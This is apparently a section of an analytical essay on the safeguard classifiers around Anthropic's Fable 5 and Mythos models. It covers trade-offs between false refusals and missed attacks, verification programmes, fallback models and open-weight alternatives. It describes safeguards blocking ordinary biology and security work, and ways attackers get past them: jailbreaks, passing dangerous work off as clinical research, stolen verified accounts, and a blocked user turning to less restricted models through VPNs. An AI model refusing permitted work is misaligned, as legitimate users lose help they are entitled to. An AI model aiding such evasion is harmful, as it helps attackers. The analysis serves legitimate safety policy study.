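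The 99% figure applies to a fixed attack. Anthropic trained the classifier specifically to block that technique, so a high rate is unsurprising, and the figure does not show how many attackers could succeed by asking in a different way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US government, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says the centre's researchers considered both versions extraordinarily strong, which suggests that the original safeguards were not unusually weak.

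When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could already find every vulnerability in Amazon's report. The new classifier therefore took little away from attackers or defenders for those vulnerabilities. It would matter more for difficult code, where Fable 5 might find vulnerabilities that Opus 4.8 cannot, and both attackers and defenders would lose that help.

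Lutnick gave reasons besides the classifier for lifting the controls. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster reports of serious jailbreaks. It's therefore unclear whether these other promises would have been enough to get the controls lifted without Anthropic also accepting more false refusals.

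### The August biology update

On August 7, Anthropic changed the biology classifier in the opposite direction. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, in the company's own testing, the update made Fable 5 pass about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 could now help people with laboratory results, symptoms and school biology, and help doctors with more of their clinical work.

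Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. The new rules require the classifier to distinguish a patient's question about an infection from a request for help changing a virus, a judgement that a single rule blocking most of biology would not require.

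The update helped professional researchers much less. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

Anthropic gave examples of why harmful and harmless requests are hard to separate in these subjects. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that cause blood pressure to crash. An attacker could describe dangerous work as research of this kind, and Anthropic believes that sophisticated attackers know how to do this.

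Anthropic checked that the retrained classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It did not report in the announcement how often the classifier missed such requests before and after the update, or how it performed against jailbreaks. The 85% therefore does not measure whether the update made the classifier miss more of these requests.

Suppose the old classifier blocked 900 of every 1,000 biology requests, and 100 of the 1,000 were harmful or dual-use. An 85% cut leaves 135 blocks. Those 135 could include all 100 of the requests Anthropic wanted to stop, or only 80 of them, in which case 20 that the old classifier might have stopped now get through.

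The first possibility is plausible because the original classifier was so crude. Questions about a blood test look very different from requests for help designing a virus, and an attacker gains little by asking only about blood tests. A classifier that learns this difference can let the model help many more people without helping attackers much. But the new classifier's boundary is more complicated, and an attacker may be able to describe a dangerous task as clinical work. Measuring how often this succeeds would require adaptive attacks on both versions.

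### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with further changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity per session for some users. The head of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models told Axios that his users had been trying to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to reduce them, in addition to wanting to be useful to scientists and programmers.

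Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than Fable 5, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin for cybersecurity. The company still reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. The safeguards intervened more often than those on Opus 5.

A better classifier could have a wider safety margin and still produce fewer false positives if it gave most programming questions much lower suspicion scores. The drop in false positives could also reflect Anthropic's definition of the term rather than a better classifier. Anthropic defines false positives here as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, and it intends to block requests in the safety margin, so a legitimate user who falls inside the margin may not count as a false positive. The cut of roughly 60% in interventions is more informative because it does not depend on that definition, but it applies only to some users.

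Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is reassuring about the worst failures, but it does not show whether less severe failures became more common. In Franco's tests, Fable 5.1 failed more often than Fable 5, though it faced a newer attacker.

Blocks fell again in early testing of Fable 5.2, which followed in November. Like the August figure, this result shows only how often the safeguards intervened. Testing every version from June to November against the same adaptive attacker and counting the missed attacks would show how much of the improvement came from better separation and how much from a higher threshold.

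### Haste and overlap

The order of events suggests that haste caused much of the burden on harmless users. Anthropic chose a very broad biology classifier so that it could release Fable 5 in June, and it says two months of work then made most of the blocks on ordinary biology questions unnecessary. It trained the classifier against Amazon's technique in less than three weeks, while the model was unavailable and it was negotiating with the government. That classifier flagged more harmless requests, and interventions on cybersecurity requests fell later.

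The tradeoff eased too quickly to be a hard limit on separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic said in June that it had to block many harmless requests to stop dangerous ones, which was true of the classifiers it had at the time. Accepting that tradeoff was a choice about when to release the model and how many missed attacks to risk, and another company might have chosen differently.

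The Fable 5 case can't show how low both error rates could go, because Anthropic never published both for the same version under the same attacks. It also concerns only one company, which was under unusual political pressure and whose models were unusually good at hacking. A less capable model would need a smaller safety margin, since attackers would gain less from each mistake.

The requests that remained blocked are more likely to reflect a lasting trade-off. In August, after the classifier had learned to recognize ordinary health questions, Anthropic still blocked requests for help with virology and drug design for everyone using the standard version of Fable 5. It planned to give legitimate researchers access through a separate programme for trusted users, and did not promise that a better classifier would eventually distinguish them from attackers by their requests.

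## Verified users, weaker fallback models and removed capabilities

Through a programme for trusted users, a company can learn who is making a request, which the request itself doesn't show. Companies can also make their mistakes less serious by passing requests they are unsure about to a weaker model. If they leave a dangerous skill out of the model, they don't have to judge requests for it.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

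Anthropic sells one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, whose safeguards block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and only users Anthropic has vetted can use it.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to about 50 organizations through Project Glasswing, which it later expanded to about 200. Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Fable 5, with its very wide safety margin, followed soon afterwards.

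Fable 5 blocked requests to find vulnerabilities, but Fable 5.1 allows them and blocks only requests to write code that exploits those vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives this change as one reason the cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often, so not all of the drop came from better separation of harmful and harmless requests. Fable 5.1 still passes requests to a weaker model if they involve penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission.

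### How users qualify

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access for security professionals:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | No default limit | Two days |
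| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

The lowest tier covers several of the tasks that models often refused to do for Campbell's student defenders. Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number.

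Red Team Access has stricter requirements. A testing firm needs a recognized accreditation or similar proof, such as recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can document past work. A company's own red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

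That confirmation addresses whether a network's owner has agreed to an attack on it, which monitors can't determine from requests alone. But Anthropic appears to accept a general assurance when the team applies instead of requiring proof for each test.

Approved users still face some safeguards. Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers may block permitted work.

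The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organizations in biomedical research to apply. Approval for cybersecurity work does not loosen the biology safeguards.

OpenAI has similar programmes. AppSec Santa (2026), a website about software security, reports that on April 30 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The company's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before approving them.

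Suppose 1,000 professionals and 10 attackers ask for a working exploit in the same words. Without more information, a company has to give both groups the same chance of getting help, so the percentage of professionals it refuses and the percentage of attackers it helps add up to 100%. Now suppose 800 of the professionals and one of the attackers pass a verification check. If the company helps only those who pass, it refuses 20% of the professionals and helps 10% of the attackers, for a total of 30%. Verification separates the two groups better, but the other 200 professionals still get no help.

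### Delay, exclusion and privacy

Some professionals lose only a few hours. An AppSec Santa writer was blocked by Claude one morning and approved that afternoon. Others wait longer because, according to Anthropic, high demand has pushed reviews for Red Team Access beyond two weeks. Even two days is a long wait for someone whose network is under attack and who has not applied in advance.

Biologists had to wait longer for the strongest model's help with their own field. In late August, when Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, Fable 5 was still passing professional biology research to a weaker model.

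Some legitimate users can't qualify. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, so a freelance penetration tester can't get the tier meant for penetration tests. In October, Anthropic listed other grounds for turning organizations away, including the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel an organization to hand over access. An honest security firm could therefore be rejected because of the country it works in. At first, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to organizations in the United States. It was also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

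Verified users also give up some privacy. Besides checking their identity, Anthropic requires most participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. The default period is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The research firm Forrester warned customers in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that data kept for safety monitoring might also become visible to governments. Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the data in storage the customer controls, which should reduce this concern for large companies but may not help an independent researcher.

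Anthropic avoids some of these drawbacks by offering some of Mythos's capabilities without direct access to the model. Its product Claude Security uses Mythos 5.2 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs. Enterprise customers can use it without joining the verification programme, according to Help Net Security. They can't ask it for an exploit, but a suggested repair still shows where the vulnerability is, as in the dispute over "fix this code".

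The published descriptions of these programmes give rules and waiting times, but not how many applicants fail, how many legitimate users never apply, or how often approved users cause harm. Outsiders therefore can't replace the example's invented numbers with real ones.

### Stolen access and real scientists

Attackers can also buy or steal someone else's verified account. These accounts are worth more to them than ordinary Fable accounts, which are still subject to Fable's safeguards, so a programme that works well also gives attackers a reason to steal from its members. If five of the 10 attackers in the example, rather than one, got verified accounts, the company would miss 50% of attackers and still refuse 20% of professionals.

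Anthropic's security requirements are meant to prevent this. Members must replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, even the lowest tier requires a login method that resists phishing. Organizations in the higher tiers must also run background checks and control the devices their staff use. These measures make a stolen password or key much less useful, but they protect less against an approved employee who misuses the model.

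An identity check can confirm someone's profession without showing what they intend to do. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes several cases in which scientists and state-backed research groups used Claude for potentially dangerous biology. One user affiliated with a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for work to make a virus more transmissible. When Claude refused, the user turned to less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from.

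Anthropic did not name the scientists or their institutions, partly because publicity could harm legitimate research. Even after an investigation, then, it can be hard to tell whether a project is harmful or legitimate. Anthropic banned some accounts and limited suspicious ones to older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

### How a fallback changes the best threshold

Sending a request to a weaker model inconveniences a harmless user less than refusing it, so a company can reroute requests more often than it could refuse them.

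Suppose a company receives one harmful request for every 1,000 harmless ones, and answering a harmful request does 1,000 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. The suspicion scores follow the bell curves from the earlier example, with a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 2 for disguised attacks. The company should block a request if answering it would do more expected damage than blocking it. With these numbers, the best threshold is 1, where a score is equally typical of attacks and harmless requests.

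Now suppose that blocked requests go to a weaker model, which gives harmless users 90% of the value they wanted and attackers nothing. Each mistake costs harmless users a tenth as much, and the best threshold falls to −0.15. The table gives the costs per 1,000 harmless requests, counting one refusal of a harmless request as 1:

| Blocked requests | Harmless requests blocked | Missed attacks | Cost to harmless users | Expected damage from attacks |
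|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 16% | 16% | 159 | 159 |
| Sent to the weaker model | 56% | 1.6% | 56 | 16 |

The company now blocks more than three times as many harmless requests, but harmless users lose only about a third as much in total, and far fewer attacks succeed. This helps explain why Anthropic could accept such a wide safety margin for Fable 5. It also means a false-refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how good the weaker model is.

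The result depends on the weaker model being useless to attackers. Let v be the share of the strong model's value that harmless users still get from the weaker one, and g the share of the damage that attackers can still do with it. If C is the cost of refusing a harmless request and H is the damage from a missed attack, the company should

- use the weaker model instead of the strong one when the odds that a request is harmful exceed (1 − v)C / (1 − g)H, and
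- refuse outright instead of using the weaker model when those odds exceed vC / gH.

The weaker model can be the best choice for a request only if the first limit is lower than the second, which is true only when v is greater than g. If the weaker model gives both groups 90% of what they want, the company should answer the least suspicious requests with the strong model and refuse the rest.

For ordinary users, v is probably high. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as its fallback scored only four points higher than Opus 4.8 alone on a general index of AI ability. Someone whose question about a blood test goes to Opus 4.8 may not notice the difference. An attacker who needs help with a much harder problem may get nothing useful, so the fallback works as intended in both cases.

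A weaker fallback model does much less for a professional who needs the same difficult answer as an attacker. It helps both of them or neither, depending on whether it can produce the answer, so v and g are about equal. A fallback therefore does little to ease the trade-off for matched harmless requests.

### When the weaker model is enough for an attacker

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stated at Fable 5's launch that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it would receive. That may be true of the hardest requests, but Opus 4.8 could find every vulnerability in Amazon's report. In Anthropic's test, an AI attacker also used Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of short hacking tasks, despite the model's safeguards.

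More recent models are closer together. Anthropic compared Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5 on two cybersecurity tests, with Opus 5.5's safeguards turned off:

| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 76.3% | 67.6% |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding known vulnerabilities) | 89.6% | 81.3% |

Opus 5.5 did about nine-tenths as well on both. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic says the two models are roughly equal at finding vulnerabilities on its other tests. If attackers could use Opus 5.5 without safeguards, g would be about 0.9 for tasks like these, so passing their requests to it would achieve little.

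This may be why Fable 5.2 still sends blocked cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. An older fallback gives both attackers and defenders less help. If Anthropic keeps improving Fable and leaves the fallback unchanged, the gap between the two models will grow, and legitimate users will lose more help with each false refusal.

Test scores are only a rough guide to v and g. To measure v and g, Anthropic would have to give both models a sample of the harmful and harmless requests that Fable blocks and compare how useful the answers are. Its announcements do not report such a test.

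### Leaving a capability out

A developer can also try to make a model worse at a dangerous task for everyone. The developer then doesn't have to judge individual users or requests, and the method still works when people run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't control which safeguards they use.

One way to remove a capability from a model is to leave material about the task, such as accounts of cyberattacks, out of its training data. But much of hacking is understanding how programs work, which a model also learns from ordinary code. Removing most of its hacking ability might therefore make the model a worse programmer.

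When a developer removes an ability from a model, defenders lose it too. Security professionals need to understand attacks, and the developer can't restore the missing knowledge for verified users by changing a setting. If the developer publishes the model's weights, attackers may be able to restore the ability by training the model on the missing material. To find out whether the removal was worthwhile, the developer would have to measure how hard it is to restore the ability and how much worse the model became at defensive work.

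### Attackers who use open models

An objection to all these measures is that attackers can use another model. They can run an open-weight model on their own computers, with no outside classifier or identity check. Strict safeguards might then mostly affect defenders who follow the rules, while attackers continue with slightly worse tools.

In Amazon's report, the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In the decomposition experiments by Brown and colleagues, an attacker with a large open-weight model gained nothing from also using GPT-5.

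The usual reply is that safeguards matter when the protected model is much stronger than the alternatives. This is why Anthropic proposed to judge a jailbreak partly by how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow. Help Net Security reports that, according to an unnamed security firm, one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by all the other leading models the firm tested. An attacker with access to Mythos could use those bugs before anyone else knew about them. But at least one other model had found each of the remaining bugs, so blocking Mythos alone would not have stopped a well-equipped attacker from finding most of them.

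Both arguments affect the best threshold, because the damage from a missed attack should include only what the attacker couldn't have done otherwise. In the example where the company refuses blocked requests, suppose an open model already lets attackers do 90% of the damage. A missed attack then adds a tenth as much damage as before, and the best threshold rises from 1 to 2.15. The company should refuse 1.6% of harmless requests instead of 16%, even though it will then miss 56% of attacks instead of 16%.

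The right threshold can therefore change quickly. In Anthropic's two cybersecurity tests, Opus 5.5 without safeguards did better than Mythos 5.1, which had come out earlier the same month. If open models catch up within months, a safeguard that keeps a new capability from attackers in June may only inconvenience defenders by December.

A temporary lead can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair software before attackers get an equally good model. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reports that the partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities with the early version of Mythos. How much protection this provides depends on how many the partners and software makers repair in time, which the count of discoveries does not measure.
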